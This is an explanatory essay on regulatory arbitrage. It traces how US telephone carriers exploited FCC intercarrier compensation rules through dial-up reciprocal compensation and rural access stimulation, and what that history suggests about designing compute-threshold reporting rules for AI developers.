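# Designing compute and model reporting rules that resist regulatory arbitrage: what telephone regulation teaches about AI thresholds

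## What regulatory arbitrage is, and how telephone and AI rules create it

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging a business to fall under a less burdensome rule without much changing the activity being regulated. It is possible wherever the law draws a line and treats the two sides differently, such as between employees and contractors, one country's tax code and another's, or local and long-distance telephone calls. Since 2023 lawmakers have drawn such lines around artificial intelligence. Developers on one side must notify a regulator, test their models and report serious incidents, while those on the other side have far fewer duties or none.

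Few AI rules are old enough to show how companies will respond to them, but telephone rules have a long record. For decades, US telephone companies exploited the dividing lines in the rules that governed them, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service between states, documented what they did and what it tried in response.

Victor Fleischer, a tax scholar, defined regulatory arbitrage as taking advantage of a gap between what a deal amounts to economically and how the rules treat it. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman 2019) repeats his example of a company that would run best as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. Other scholars sort the practice by where the gap lies. Jurisdictional arbitrage uses differences between places. Before the EU's strict privacy law took effect, for example, Facebook changed its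 terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, handled the data of 1.5 billion users. Categorical arbitrage uses differences between legal labels. Pandora, an internet radio company, bought a broadcast station so that it could claim the lower music royalties of a mixed internet and broadcast business.

Ordinary financial arbitrage helps to close the price difference it exploits, because traders buy where the price is low and sell where it is high. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) found that the difference persists when regulation is what makes identical transactions cost different amounts. This fits the telephone record, where companies could exploit a rate difference for years without narrowing it, because regulators had set the rates.

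Companies also restructure for good reasons unrelated to the rules. One test is whether the firm would still make the change if the same rule applied on both sides of the line. Many real cases are mixed. Pollman attributes Uber's low fares partly to classifying drivers as contractors, which is arbitrage, and its popularity partly to an app that made rides easier to find, which is not.

The line between regulatory arbitrage and law-breaking is harder to draw. A firm that reports false facts to a regulator breaks the law, while a firm that changes its circumstances and reports them truthfully usually does not. Lawyers call conduct between the two "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. Pollman credits the word to the legal scholar Leo Katz in 1996, but a London think tank had already published a book of essays called *Tax avoision* (Ilersic, 1979).

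Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) applied the idea to the EU AI Act in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They counted conduct as avoision only if it complied with the letter of the Act, ran against its intent, and made economic sense for the firm. They then sorted the possible moves by what the firm tries to escape:

- The Act's scope. A firm puts a human reviewer on top of an AI system and argues that the product is no longer autonomous enough to count as one.
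- Its obligations, through an exemption. A firm labels commercial work as scientific research, which the Act leaves alone.
- A stricter category within the Act. A developer keeps its model just below the amount of computation at which heavier duties begin.

Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act itself, so they relied on precedents from other areas of regulation. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce similar crops that fell outside the definition. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international whaling rules. These cases show that firms and governments engage in avoision, but not how often AI developers will.

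Partnoy also objects to calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal". In the abstract of his 2019 article in the *Georgetown Law Journal* (volume 107), he proposes looking at whether the decision-makers reasonably believed that their transaction deserved the favourable treatment. On that view, a firm near the border cannot be certain of its position and has to count that uncertainty among the drawbacks.

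### When restructuring pays

Fleischer's condition for arbitrage is that the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. Adding the risk of punishment gives a simple decision rule. A firm restructures when

G > C + (p × F)

where G is the payment it gains or the burden it avoids, C is the cost of restructuring, including any loss of quality in the product, p is the probability that a regulator or court rejects the arrangement, and F is what the firm then has to pay.

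Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs a company $10 million a year. The company could escape the rule by splitting one product into two, which would cost $4 million a year in duplicated work. Its lawyers estimate a 10 percent chance that the regulator rejects the split and imposes a $30 million penalty, so the expected penalty is $3 million. Splitting the product would therefore cost $7 million and save $10 million, so the company does it.

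A regulator can change that answer in several ways. If it simplifies the rule so that compliance costs $5 million, the split no longer saves money. If it counts the two halves as one product, the company must change the product itself to avoid the rule, which may cost far more than $4 million. If it presumes that any split is a sham unless the company proves otherwise, the chance of rejection might rise to 25 percent. The expected penalty would then be $7.5 million and the total cost $11.5 million, so the company would not make the split.

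Whether the gain is fixed or grows with sales matters as much as its size. The company in the example saves a fixed $10 million. If the rule had instead entitled it to a fee on every unit sold, doubling its sales would have doubled G and left C almost unchanged. Telephone companies collected fees of this kind.

Real firms weigh more than these four quantities. Fleischer listed legal, transactional, professional, ethical and political constraints, and thought the professional and ethical ones nearly trivial in practice. Pollman adds public tolerance. In 2017 London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence, citing among other things a software tool that companies in the Uber group had used to evade enforcement elsewhere. The rule can account for these constraints through a larger C or F, but a firm can rarely estimate the increase in advance.

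### Who paid whom for a telephone call

Until the 1970s most Americans bought both local and long-distance service from the Bell System, which AT&T owned. Regulators kept local bills low by letting AT&T charge far more than cost for long-distance service, and AT&T moved the surplus to its local companies through internal accounts. A court-ordered breakup, settled in 1982 and carried out in 1984, separated the local companies from AT&T's long-distance business. According to the FCC's *Reforming Legacy Rules for an All-IP Future* (2026), the agency wrote uniform access charge rules in 1983 to replace the older agreements between companies. Transfers within AT&T had become charges between separate companies, and the company collecting a charge could try to increase it.

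The payments depended on the type of call. Goldfarb (2005), in *Intercarrier Compensation*, a primer for Congress, gives a simple example. A, a customer of local carrier Y, calls B, a customer of local carrier Z. A pays only Y, but Z carries the call over the last stretch to B's home, so Y pays Z a per-minute fee called reciprocal compensation. Congress required such arrangements between competing local carriers in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, at rates meant to approximate the additional cost of finishing the call. Some neighbouring companies had long used an older system, bill-and-keep, in which each carrier recovered its costs from its own customers and neither paid the other.

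For a long-distance call, the caller paid a long-distance carrier, which paid the local carrier at each end a per-minute access charge for starting or finishing the call. The FCC set the rules for these charges on calls between states, and state commissions set them for calls within a state.

Rural access charges were the highest. The GAO (2002), the auditing arm of Congress, noted that serving a customer costs more where people live far apart. Regulators did not want rural households to pay the difference, so they let rural carriers collect above-cost access charges. Rural calling areas were also small, so more calls counted as long-distance and incurred the charge. A rural carriers' association cited by Goldfarb estimated that these carriers drew 26 percent of their revenue from access charges, compared with 10 percent for the Bell companies. City callers covered much of the subsidy because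 long-distance carriers had to charge nationally averaged prices.

Two features of this system invited arbitrage. One was that rates varied widely for the same work. Goldfarb's 2005 averages run from 0.1 cents a minute for calls to an internet provider to 5.1 cents for in-state long-distance calls to a small rural carrier. At those rates, the carrier that completed a ten-minute call received 1 cent or 51 cents depending on the call's legal category, although the switching and transport were basically the same. Individual rates went as high as 35.9 cents a minute. Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC, wrote in a separate statement on that year's reform proposal that treating identical uses of the network differently created opportunities for regulatory arbitrage.

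The other feature was a captive payer. B chose carrier Z, but Y or the long-distance carrier paid Z's fee. If Z raised it, B had no reason to switch, and the paying carrier had no other route to B's telephone. In a 2001 order on dial-up internet calls, the FCC concluded that any system that lets a carrier recover costs from other carriers instead of from its own customers could distort the market. That reasoning favors bill-and-keep, which the FCC adopted in 2011 for most charges for completing a call and proposed in February 2026 to extend to the rest.

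### Why AI rules count training operations

A developer trains an AI model by running a very large number of arithmetic steps over a body of data while adjusting the model's internal values. Training compute is the total number of these steps, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip in common use at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25, the EU's threshold for its strictest class of model, would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week.

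Lawmakers would like to regulate by risk, but they cannot measure risk before a model exists, so they use training compute as a proxy. Researchers have found that more training compute goes with lower loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it fails. Each of these correlations is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They defended it as a first filter because it has practical advantages that better measures lack. A developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design, and it rises with the developer's spending, so most small firms fall below the threshold. Capability tests could then be used to decide what precautions a model needs.

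How well a compute threshold works depends on whether developers can lower their compute count without losing capability. Heim and Koessler thought this difficult because, for a given design and training method, less compute produces a weaker model. That is true, but developers can change the method. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including using more compute when the model answers questions, which compute thresholds don't count. It concludes that thresholds are still useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises a problem of evidence, because regulators rely on figures that developers report about themselves.

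AI rules also draw lines that don't depend on compute. Some depend on how a product or company is classified: whether the product is a general-purpose AI model or a system for a particular use, whether its developer has released it as open source, and whether the company counts as its provider or only as a user of someone else's model. Others depend on an event, such as putting a model on the market or learning of a serious incident. A firm can respond to a compute threshold by reducing the operations that count toward it, to a classification by describing its product as something else, and to an event by postponing it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric, as well as the number, when the metric stops serving its purpose.

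### Where the two fields differ

Telephone arbitrage brought carriers cash from other companies. According to an appeals court ruling that FindLaw reproduces, carriers entered the business simply to serve internet providers, and earned so much in reciprocal compensation that they could pay those customers to sign up. An AI developer that stays below a threshold receives no such payment. It saves staff time and compliance costs, and it limits its exposure because it has fewer duties to breach and creates fewer documents for regulators or litigants to use. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. A firm can save these sums only once per model, whereas a carrier's income rose with every extra minute. The savings are probably too small to change a leading developer's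 plans.

The difference also affects who notices the arbitrage. A long-distance carrier that paid inflated charges had the invoices, a count of the minutes and a strong motive to complain. No company receives a bill when a developer trains a model just under the threshold, so an AI regulator has to get its evidence another way.

It is also harder to tell when an AI firm has escaped a rule while carrying on as before. A minute of telephone traffic needs much the same equipment whatever its legal category. But a developer that trains a smaller model to avoid a threshold may have built a less dangerous one, which was the rule's purpose, or may have reached the same capability by another route, and regulators cannot tell which from the compute figure.

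The remedies also differ. The FCC could remove much of the payoff from arbitrage by cutting charges between carriers to zero, since carriers could still bill their own customers. Lawmakers can lighten an AI reporting duty, but they cannot remove the burden entirely without giving up the reports.

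## Dial-up internet calls and payments between local carriers

In the late 1990s most American internet users went online over an ordinary telephone line. A modem dialled the local number of an internet provider, which connected the caller to the rest of the internet. The caller usually bought telephone service from the incumbent, the established local carrier that had held a monopoly until the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local markets to competition. The internet provider typically bought its lines from one of the new carriers that entered under the Act. The incumbent handed the call to the new carrier and, in most states, owed it a per-minute fee, called reciprocal compensation, for completing the call.

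Regulators had assumed that calls between two local carriers would roughly balance. If each sends the other a million minutes, the two bills cancel, and an inflated rate does little harm. Internet providers upset the balance because their modems answered calls but almost never made any. The calls were also long. Subscribers paid flat monthly fees to both the incumbent and the internet provider, so a longer session cost them nothing extra, but the incumbent paid the other carrier by the minute.

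Someone online for an hour a day uses 1,800 minutes in a 30-day month. The table multiplies those minutes by rates from contracts signed before 2001 and by the caps that the FCC then imposed. The contract rates and the caps both appear in the order, *Implementation of the Local Competition Provisions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (2001).

| Rate per minute | Where it applied | Monthly payment for one subscriber |
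|---|---|---|
| $0.0030 | Level 3's contract with Bell Atlantic, 1999 | $5.40 |
| $0.0020 | ICG's and KMC's contracts with BellSouth, 2000 | $3.60 |
| $0.0015 | FCC cap, first 6 months from June 2001 | $2.70 |
| $0.0010 | FCC cap, next 18 months | $1.80 |
| $0.0007 | FCC cap, from June 2003 | $1.26 |

A new carrier serving an internet provider with 10,000 such subscribers could bill $54,000 a month at the 1999 rate and $12,600 under the final cap.

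The four largest incumbents told the FCC that new carriers completed, on average, 18 times as much traffic as they originated, and billed about $2 billion a year, some 90 percent of it for internet-bound calls. The incumbents had an interest in large numbers, but Focal, a new carrier, put the total for 2000 at $1.98 billion, and the new carriers did not contradict the 90 percent. At 0.3 cents a minute, the internet-bound share of $1.8 billion pays for 600 billion minutes, or an hour a day for 27 million people over a year.

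SBC, an incumbent, cited new carriers that gave free service to internet providers that installed equipment in the new carriers' switching centres, and others that offered providers a share of the payments. Verizon, formerly Bell Atlantic, described one that gave free long-distance calls to people who went online by dial-up but not to those who used cable or DSL. Some internet providers tried to become telephone carriers themselves, and the FCC found that the payments had led a few operators into fraudulent schemes to generate dial-up minutes.

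### Whether an internet call was local

FCC rules limited reciprocal compensation to local calls. The incumbents argued that a call to an internet provider was not local, because it continued through the provider's equipment to websites in other states. The new carriers answered that the call ended at the provider's modem, in the caller's area, and that a separate communication began there.

In February 1999 the FCC agreed with the incumbents. It applied its usual test for whether a call is interstate, which considers where the communication begins and ends and ignores the switches in between. Bell Atlantic welcomed the ruling and said it should end the "misinterpretations" that let some companies collect large fees for internet calls. But the FCC did not replace the old rate with a federal one. It left payment to contracts and state commissions, and most states ordered the incumbents to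 keep paying. The incumbents went to court, as did the new carriers.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck the ruling down on March 24, 2000, in *Bell Atlantic Telephone Companies v. Federal Communications Commission*. The judges accepted the test for deciding whether a call was interstate, but faulted the FCC for not explaining why the same test should decide which carrier pays. Under the FCC's own definition, a call terminates when the last switch delivers it to the called party, and the internet provider looked like the called party. MCI WorldCom, a new carrier, had compared internet providers to pizza delivery firms and travel agencies, which also use telecommunications to serve the people who call them. The FCC's lawyers had drawn much the same comparison in an earlier case. The judges remarked that the payments were "hardly 'reciprocal'", but this did not help the incumbents.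 Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, in *D.C. Circuit Overturns FCC Reciprocal Compensation Order* (2000), expected the state-ordered payments to continue while the FCC rewrote its rules.

### The 2001 order

The FCC tried again in April 2001. Section 251(g) of the Act preserved certain older arrangements between carriers, and the FCC now read it as removing internet calls from the reciprocal compensation requirement. That let the agency set the terms itself under section 201, its general power over interstate service. It thought bill-and-keep would probably work best, but carriers had signed contracts expecting to be able to bill, so it adopted an interim scheme meant to last three years.

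The FCC took the falling rate caps from recent contracts and a proposal by the new carriers' trade association. It made no finding about what it cost to deliver a call. A carrier with higher costs could charge the difference to the internet providers it served. Where a state had already ordered a lower rate or no payment, the state's order still applied.

A cap on price still rewards a carrier for adding minutes, so the FCC also capped the number of minutes that could earn payment. A carrier's limit for 2001 was four times its first-quarter volume, plus 10 percent. The limit rose another 10 percent in 2002 and then stayed flat. A carrier that billed for 100 million minutes in the first quarter of 2001 could collect on 440 million that year, and on 484 million in 2002 and again in 2003. It could carry more minutes, but it or its customers had to cover the cost. The FCC's 10 percent rate was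 the top of the range the new carriers had forecast, which was growth of 7 to 10 percent a year. The incumbents had forecast about 40 percent.

Carriers that had not been exchanging traffic in a market before the order received no payment for internet calls there, since they had made no plans that depended on the money. The Act let a carrier adopt the terms of another carrier's existing contract, and the order would take effect 30 days after publication. Starting on the day of publication, the FCC barred carriers from adopting the internet-call rates in existing contracts, to prevent a rush into old high-rate contracts before the order took effect.

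The cap applied only to internet-bound calls, which some carriers could not distinguish from other calls. The FCC therefore adopted a rebuttable presumption that any minutes a carrier received beyond three for every minute it sent were internet-bound. Suppose a new carrier sends an incumbent 10 million minutes and receives 100 million. The first 30 million earn the ordinary local rate, and the other 70 million fall under the cap. With a local rate of $0.003 a minute and a cap of $0.0015, the carrier collects $90,000 plus $105,000, or $195,000, compared with $300,000 before the cap.

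The 3:1 ratio came from the states. New York in 1999 and Texas in 2000 had used it to decide which traffic earned a lower rate, while Massachusetts had used 2:1. Level 3's contract with SBC also used 3:1, but its contract with Verizon used 10:1. The FCC defended its choice as consistent with state practice, which is a reason to pick a familiar number but not evidence that 3:1 separates internet traffic from other calls.

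Either side could rebut the presumption before a state commission. A new carrier could show that traffic above the ratio went to ordinary customers, and an incumbent could show that traffic below it went to internet providers. Until the commission decided, the incumbent paid the presumed rate, and the parties settled the difference afterwards. Without the incumbent's right to challenge traffic below the ratio, a new carrier could have signed up customers who make many calls, and each extra outgoing minute would have qualified three more incoming minutes for the higher rate.

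The FCC also had to stop incumbents from exploiting the caps. Incumbents paid out on internet calls but collected on calls from mobile phones, because people called landlines from mobiles more often than the reverse. If the FCC had capped only internet calls, incumbents could have paid the low rate and still collected the high one. Under the "mirroring" rule, an incumbent could use the caps only if it offered to exchange all traffic subject to reciprocal compensation at the same rate. Otherwise, it had to pay the state-approved rate on internet calls too. Where a new carrier accepted the offer, internet and voice calls earned the same rate, and whether a call counted as an internet call mattered only for the limits on volume and new markets.

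### The new carriers' defence and the dissent

The new carriers argued that they had earned the money because delivering a call to an internet provider took the same switching as delivering one to a household, and they did that work in the incumbent's place. The FCC largely agreed about the cost. It found no inherent difference between the two kinds of call, so it refused to let incumbents treat them differently. But it objected that the new carriers could also charge the internet providers, which reciprocal compensation did not take into account. It also inferred from the carriers' choice of customers that the payments exceeded their costs. If the payments only covered costs, a carrier would have no reason to prefer internet providers, yet these accounted for 90 percent of the billings.

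The new carriers also blamed the incumbents for the size of the bills. They argued that the incumbents had insisted on above-cost rates in the first contracts, which led new carriers to seek customers who received many calls. They said regulators needed only to lower rates to cost, and that rates were already falling as contracts expired. The FCC replied that no single rate would solve the problem. Rates reflected an incumbent's average costs, so a new carrier could always seek customers who were cheaper than average to serve, and regulators could not set a separate rate for every carrier. The FCC was right that a lower rate would not have removed the whole windfall, but it could not say how much would have remained because it had made no finding on actual costs.

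In 2001 the agency also reversed itself on bill-and-keep. In 1996 it had allowed states to impose the arrangement only where traffic was roughly balanced, for fear that carriers would otherwise seek out customers who mostly made calls. It now said that this concern had "missed the mark", since a carrier must recover the cost of originating a call from the caller and cannot pass it on to another carrier.

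One commissioner voted against the order. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth* called the caps nationwide price regulation and preferred to let carriers renegotiate their contracts or ask state commissions to review them. Furchtgott-Roth also wanted the FCC to reconsider its rule on adopting other carriers' terms, which he thought gave carriers perverse incentives when they renegotiated. His legal objection was that section 251(g) never mentions reciprocal compensation. Two months earlier, the FCC had told the same appeals court that the section was only a transitional measure. He predicted another round of litigation.

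### How the caps survived in court

He was right. In *WorldCom, Inc. v. FCC*, decided on May 3, 2002, the D.C. Circuit held that section 251(g) was "worded simply as a transitional device" and could not support the order. But the court thought the FCC might find another legal basis, so it sent the order back without cancelling it. The caps stayed in force while the agency looked for a justification.

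Core Communications, a new carrier that served internet providers, spent most of the next decade fighting the restrictions. It first asked the FCC to stop applying them. In October 2004 the agency dropped the growth caps and the new-markets rule but kept the rate caps and mirroring, and the appeals court upheld that decision in 2006. Core also asked the court for a writ of mandamus, an order compelling an agency to do its duty, because the FCC had still not given a legal basis for the caps. The court granted the writ on July 8, 2008, calling the six-year delay "egregious," and said the rules would lapse unless the FCC gave a legal basis by November 5 (Garland 2008, *In re Core Communications*).

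The FCC met the deadline by changing its position again, holding that internet-bound calls fell under the Act's reciprocal compensation section, as the new carriers had argued from the start. But the calls were also interstate, so it could still regulate their price under section 201, and it kept the $0.0007 cap and the mirroring rule.

Core appealed again, arguing that Congress's specific rule for reciprocal compensation should override the FCC's general power over rates. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in January 2010. Judge Stephen Williams, who had written the 2000 and 2002 opinions against the FCC, held that neither provision was more specific. Courthouse News reported his reasoning that the two overlapped and that dial-up calls came under both. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. By then the FCC had given three legal accounts of dial-up calls. The court had rejected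 the first two, but the price limit introduced with the second had stayed in force throughout.

Some of the bills took longer to settle. *AT&T Corp v. Core Communications* (Roth, 2015) decided a dispute over calls that Core had completed for AT&T's customers between 2004 and 2009. At the capped rate, about $254,000 was at stake.

### What ended the scheme

The final cap was 77 percent lower than the per-minute rate in Level 3's 1999 contract, but the FCC's order did not cause the whole fall. Level 3's contract with SBC, made before the order, already provided for an average rate of $0.0007 by June 2002, a year before the cap reached that level. Regulation also influenced such contracts, because the FCC had warned new carriers in its 1999 ruling that the payments might stop.

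Broadband then eliminated the calls. A cable or DSL connection is always on, so no telephone call takes place and neither carrier has minutes to bill. By 2008 the FCC was telling the appeals court that Core's complaint was less urgent because customers were increasingly leaving dial-up. The order's caps limited the payments while dial-up was still common, and broadband then ended the business. The court record does not show whether the caps alone would have been enough to end it.

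The FCC still let one carrier bill another by the minute for calls that the billing carrier's own customer attracted. The order also did not change access charges on long-distance calls. By Goldfarb's figures, the charges for in-state calls to small rural carriers were still more than 70 times the final cap.

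## Free conference lines and rural access charges

Regulators had set rural access charges for exchanges with little traffic. Some local carriers multiplied their income from these charges by attracting calls from elsewhere, usually in partnership with companies that ran free conference lines or chat lines. The FCC calls this practice access stimulation, also known as traffic pumping.

### How a free call earns money

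Suppose a small carrier in Iowa signs up a conference-call company. The company puts its equipment in the carrier's exchange, receives Iowa telephone numbers and advertises free conferences nationwide. When 20 people meet for an hour, each dials in separately, so the meeting generates 1,200 minutes of calls. The callers' long-distance carriers pay the Iowa carrier an access charge for each minute. The Iowa carrier shares that money with the conference company, which can therefore charge callers nothing.

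If the company hosts 10,000 such meetings a month, the exchange receives 12 million minutes. The table shows what those minutes would earn at rates from different years.

| Rate per minute | Where and when it applied | Payment for 12 million minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $0.051 | Average for in-state calls to small rural carriers, 2005 | $612,000 |
| $0.005 | Cap for small rural carriers, from July 2016 | $60,000 |
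| $0.0007 | Cap for large carriers, from July 2016 | $8,400 |
| $0 | Large carriers from July 2017, small rural carriers by July 2020 | $0 |

The 2005 average comes from Goldfarb. The two caps come from the FCC's *Connect America Fund* (2011), which cut access charges in steps. They apply only to the last switch on the route. At half a cent a minute, a carrier that gave half the revenue to the conference company would keep $30,000 a month.

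Regulators calculate a small rural carrier's rate from its costs plus an allowed profit. A hypothetical exchange that costs $5,000 a month to run and handles 1 million minutes needs to charge half a cent a minute. If conference calls then add 12 million minutes a month, its costs barely change, but its revenue rises from $5,000 to $65,000. Until 2011, no general FCC rule required a carrier with a revenue-sharing deal to lower its rate when its traffic jumped.

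New carriers, which the FCC calls competitive carriers, could do this more easily than the established rural companies. They based their rates on those of the incumbent in the same area. Judge Silberman explained in *Great Lakes Communication Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021) that they could also choose where to operate, which gave them an incentive to go where the incumbent's rates were high.

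The long-distance carrier had a duty to complete its customers' calls, and section 254(g) of the Communications Act prevented it from billing the people who dialled conference lines for the extra cost. It therefore spread the cost over all its customers, so the callers faced no extra charge that might have discouraged them from using the service.

### The 2011 rule and the move to intermediate carriers

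At first the FCC dealt with the practice case by case. In November 2009 it ruled that Farmers and Merchants, a local carrier, had broken the Communications Act by billing Qwest access charges for calls to conference companies. The law firm alert *FCC Reiterates its Opposition to Rural ILEC's Access Charge Billing* (Garvey Schubert Barer, 2010) reports that the FCC repeated that conclusion in March 2010, in its third order on reconsideration in the case.

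In October 2011 the FCC adopted a general rule. A local carrier was engaged in access stimulation if it met both of these conditions:

- It had an agreement to share access revenue that would, over its life, result in a net payment to the other party. The agreement could be "express, implied, written or oral".
- Either it received at least three interstate minutes for every one it sent in a calendar month, or its interstate minutes in a month had more than doubled from the same month a year earlier.

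The FCC required a carrier that met the test to lower its rates, but did not ban the practice. A small rural carrier had to recalculate its rates for its higher volume, and a competitive carrier had to match the large carrier with the lowest rates in the state. In the example above, cutting the rate from $0.005 to $0.0007 would reduce a competitive carrier's monthly income from $60,000 to $8,400.

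The FCC had used the same 3:1 ratio to identify dial-up traffic, but here it counted only together with an agreement. NTCA (2019), a trade association of rural carriers, later reminded the FCC that this was because a ratio or growth rate alone could catch a carrier whose traffic had grown through ordinary economic development. The FCC had given a customer support centre as an example.

Carriers responded by ending the agreements. The FCC's *Updating the Intercarrier Compensation Regime To Eliminate Access Arbitrage* (2019) collects descriptions of how access charges could still fund conference lines. If one owner held both the local carrier and the conference company, the carrier could keep all the access revenue, sharing none with a third party, and let the conference company run at a loss. An intermediate carrier could also collect the charges and pay an affiliated conference company, leaving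 the local carrier out of the transaction. T-Mobile reported that some local carriers had set up shell companies as intermediaries and taken a share of the fees.

Carriers had another reason to use intermediaries. A call to a rural exchange usually passes through a tandem, a switch that connects other switches, and then over a transport line to the exchange. Each step has its own access charge. The 2011 schedule cut the charge for the final switch to zero, but it cut tandem charges to zero only where a large carrier delivered the call and that carrier or an affiliate owned the tandem. If another company owned the tandem, the long-distance carrier still paid that company by the minute.

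Most of the traffic went through two intermediate carriers, Aureon in Iowa and South Dakota Network. Both were set up about 30 years earlier to give small rural carriers a shared connection to the competing long-distance companies. When the FCC authorised the two networks, it required long-distance carriers to use them to reach the local carriers they served. Their rates were based on the ordinary volume of calls to remote exchanges. Other intermediaries could win business by charging slightly less, though still well above cost, and AT&T called the regulated rate a "price umbrella" for them.

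### Who supplied the cost estimates

Before the 2011 rule, Verizon estimated that access stimulation cost long-distance carriers $330 million to $440 million a year. In the proceeding that led to the 2019 order, long-distance carriers put the cost at $60 million to $80 million. Taken at face value, these estimates imply a fall of 76 to 86 percent. The FCC took them as evidence that the 2011 rule had been an important step. But the 2011 order was also reducing the charge for the final switch to zero, so the estimates do not show how much of the fall came from the access stimulation test.

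Companies that paid the charges also supplied most of the figures on where the traffic went:

- AT&T said that twice as many minutes a month went to Redfield, South Dakota, which has about 2,300 people and one exchange, as to all of Verizon's 90 exchanges in New York City.
- Sprint said that Iowa, with less than 1 percent of the US population, accounted for 11 percent of its long-distance minutes and 48 percent of its access payments.
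- Sprint also said that fewer than 0.2 percent of its subscribers called the numbers concerned, while 56 percent of its access payments went to the carriers behind them.

Commenters named at least 21 competitive carriers in at least 11 states. The record contained no small rural incumbent that was still doing it.

These companies wanted the FCC to act, and some parties complained that it had too little data. The FCC had asked for cost figures in 2018. According to Silberman, the carriers and conference companies that later sued used the $60 million to $80 million estimate in their main argument about consumers, rather than offering a lower one. They argued that it was tiny beside the $20.7 billion that long-distance carriers earned from the people who used conference lines. By those figures, the charges were less than half a percent of revenue. Both sides therefore relied on the estimate,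 although neither had an independent audit of it.

### The 2019 rule

In September 2019 the FCC kept the 2011 test and added two that did not require a revenue-sharing agreement. A competitive carrier now counted as an access stimulator if it received at least six interstate minutes for every one it sent in a calendar month. A small rural incumbent counted if, averaged over three months, it received at least ten interstate minutes for every one it sent and at least 500,000 interstate minutes a month at one exchange.

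Inteliquent, an intermediate carrier, had recommended 6:1, double the existing ratio. Teliax, another carrier, argued that a tighter ratio would catch ordinary growth. Even 6:1 was too strict for small rural incumbents. NTCA showed that it would catch about 4 percent of those in a national revenue pool, although they were not stimulating traffic. Their customers had moved outgoing calls to mobile phones and internet services but still received calls on their landlines, and in small communities a busy season could distort the ratio for a month or two.

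AT&T and NTCA proposed the separate 10:1 test at a meeting after the comment period had closed. The FCC published its final agenda the same day, and under its rules this prevented anyone else from responding.

The FCC also shifted tandem and transport charges to the access-stimulating carrier, which now had to name the route by which calls reached it and pay the charges on that route. The carrier could recover the money from its conference companies. If one company owned both the carrier and the intermediary, it would now be paying itself. The FCC also ended the requirement that long-distance carriers use the Iowa and South Dakota networks for this traffic.

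If the conference company in the earlier example uses a competitive carrier that receives 12 million interstate minutes a month, the carrier would have to send more than 2 million to stay below 6:1. Wide Voice, a competitive carrier in the proceeding, suggested that firms might do this by taking on toll-free traffic, which counts as outgoing, or by moving calls to other carriers. The FCC replied that it had no evidence of anyone escaping the 3:1 ratio in that way. It counted actual minutes through the switch, from all sources, so a carrier could not improve its ratio by billing some calls differently. A carrier caught by the 6:1 test had to stay below the ratio for six consecutive months to lose the label.

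The FCC rejected several other designs:

- Under its own 2018 proposal, a carrier could have avoided the charges by letting long-distance carriers connect to it directly. The FCC dropped this option because a carrier could set up somewhere too remote to reach, or wait until a long-distance carrier had built a line and then move the traffic elsewhere.
- Inteliquent wanted the definition to cover only carriers that billed for more than 10 miles of transport. The FCC pointed out that a carrier could then bill for just under 10 miles while receiving 1,000 minutes for every one it sent.
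- Wide Voice wanted the FCC to cap transport at 15 miles or shift only the mileage charges. Wide Voice did not charge for transport.
- The FCC again refused to ban access stimulation outright, because nobody had shown how to write a ban that would leave ordinary carriers alone.

Several competitive carriers and conference companies challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that the 6:1 ratio was arbitrary. The court upheld the order in July 2021. Judge Silberman agreed that the ratio was arbitrary in the sense that a 60-mile-an-hour speed limit is, but found it reasonable for the FCC's purpose. The court also accepted the more lenient test for small rural incumbents, which served fixed areas and could not pursue conference companies around the country. Silberman expected the question to become moot once the FCC finished moving to bill-and-keep.

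### The case for free calls

The carriers and conference companies defended the business. A group of competitive carriers said that more than 5 million people a month used the services they hosted, including charities, churches, small businesses and government agencies. HD Tandem, an intermediate carrier, counted 75 million users in a year. Several thousand people who used free calling services wrote to the FCC asking it not to change the rules.

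The FCC accepted that the services had value for their users, but objected that others paid for them. It said the cost was spread across more than 455 million voice subscriptions, and that most of those subscribers never called such a number. As evidence, it cited two very different figures in the same paragraph without reconciling them. HD Tandem's 75 million users equal about one in six of those subscriptions, while Sprint's figure was fewer than one subscriber in 500. The two may cover different periods and different groups of callers, but by either figure, most customers were paying for a service they did not use.

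The FCC expected people who valued conference calls at more than their cost to keep buying them at a competitive price, and the others to stop. Free services also had an advantage over conference companies that charged their own customers. Aureon instead proposed letting long-distance carriers charge an extra cent a minute for these calls, so that callers would have a price to consider. The FCC replied that it had no evidence that the calls cost a cent a minute, and that the surcharge would confuse customers and affect mobile plans.

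Some carriers said they used the money to build rural broadband. The FCC answered that a carrier's spending plans were irrelevant to whether its rate was reasonable. Congress had told the FCC in 1996 to replace hidden subsidies for rural service with open ones, and it already ran a fund for that purpose.

Daniel Ingberman, an expert for the competitive carriers, made a more careful version of the argument. A small network has high costs per minute because its fixed costs are spread over few minutes. Extra traffic would lower its average cost a lot, while the same traffic would make little difference to a large network's. Ingberman concluded that sending conference calls to small rural networks would lower prices there and leave people better off overall.

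The FCC found no reason to expect lower prices. Federal support already kept rural rates close to urban ones, and a carrier whose costs per minute had fallen could keep the savings. The FCC also found that Ingberman's model assumed bill-and-keep and so left out the payments in dispute.

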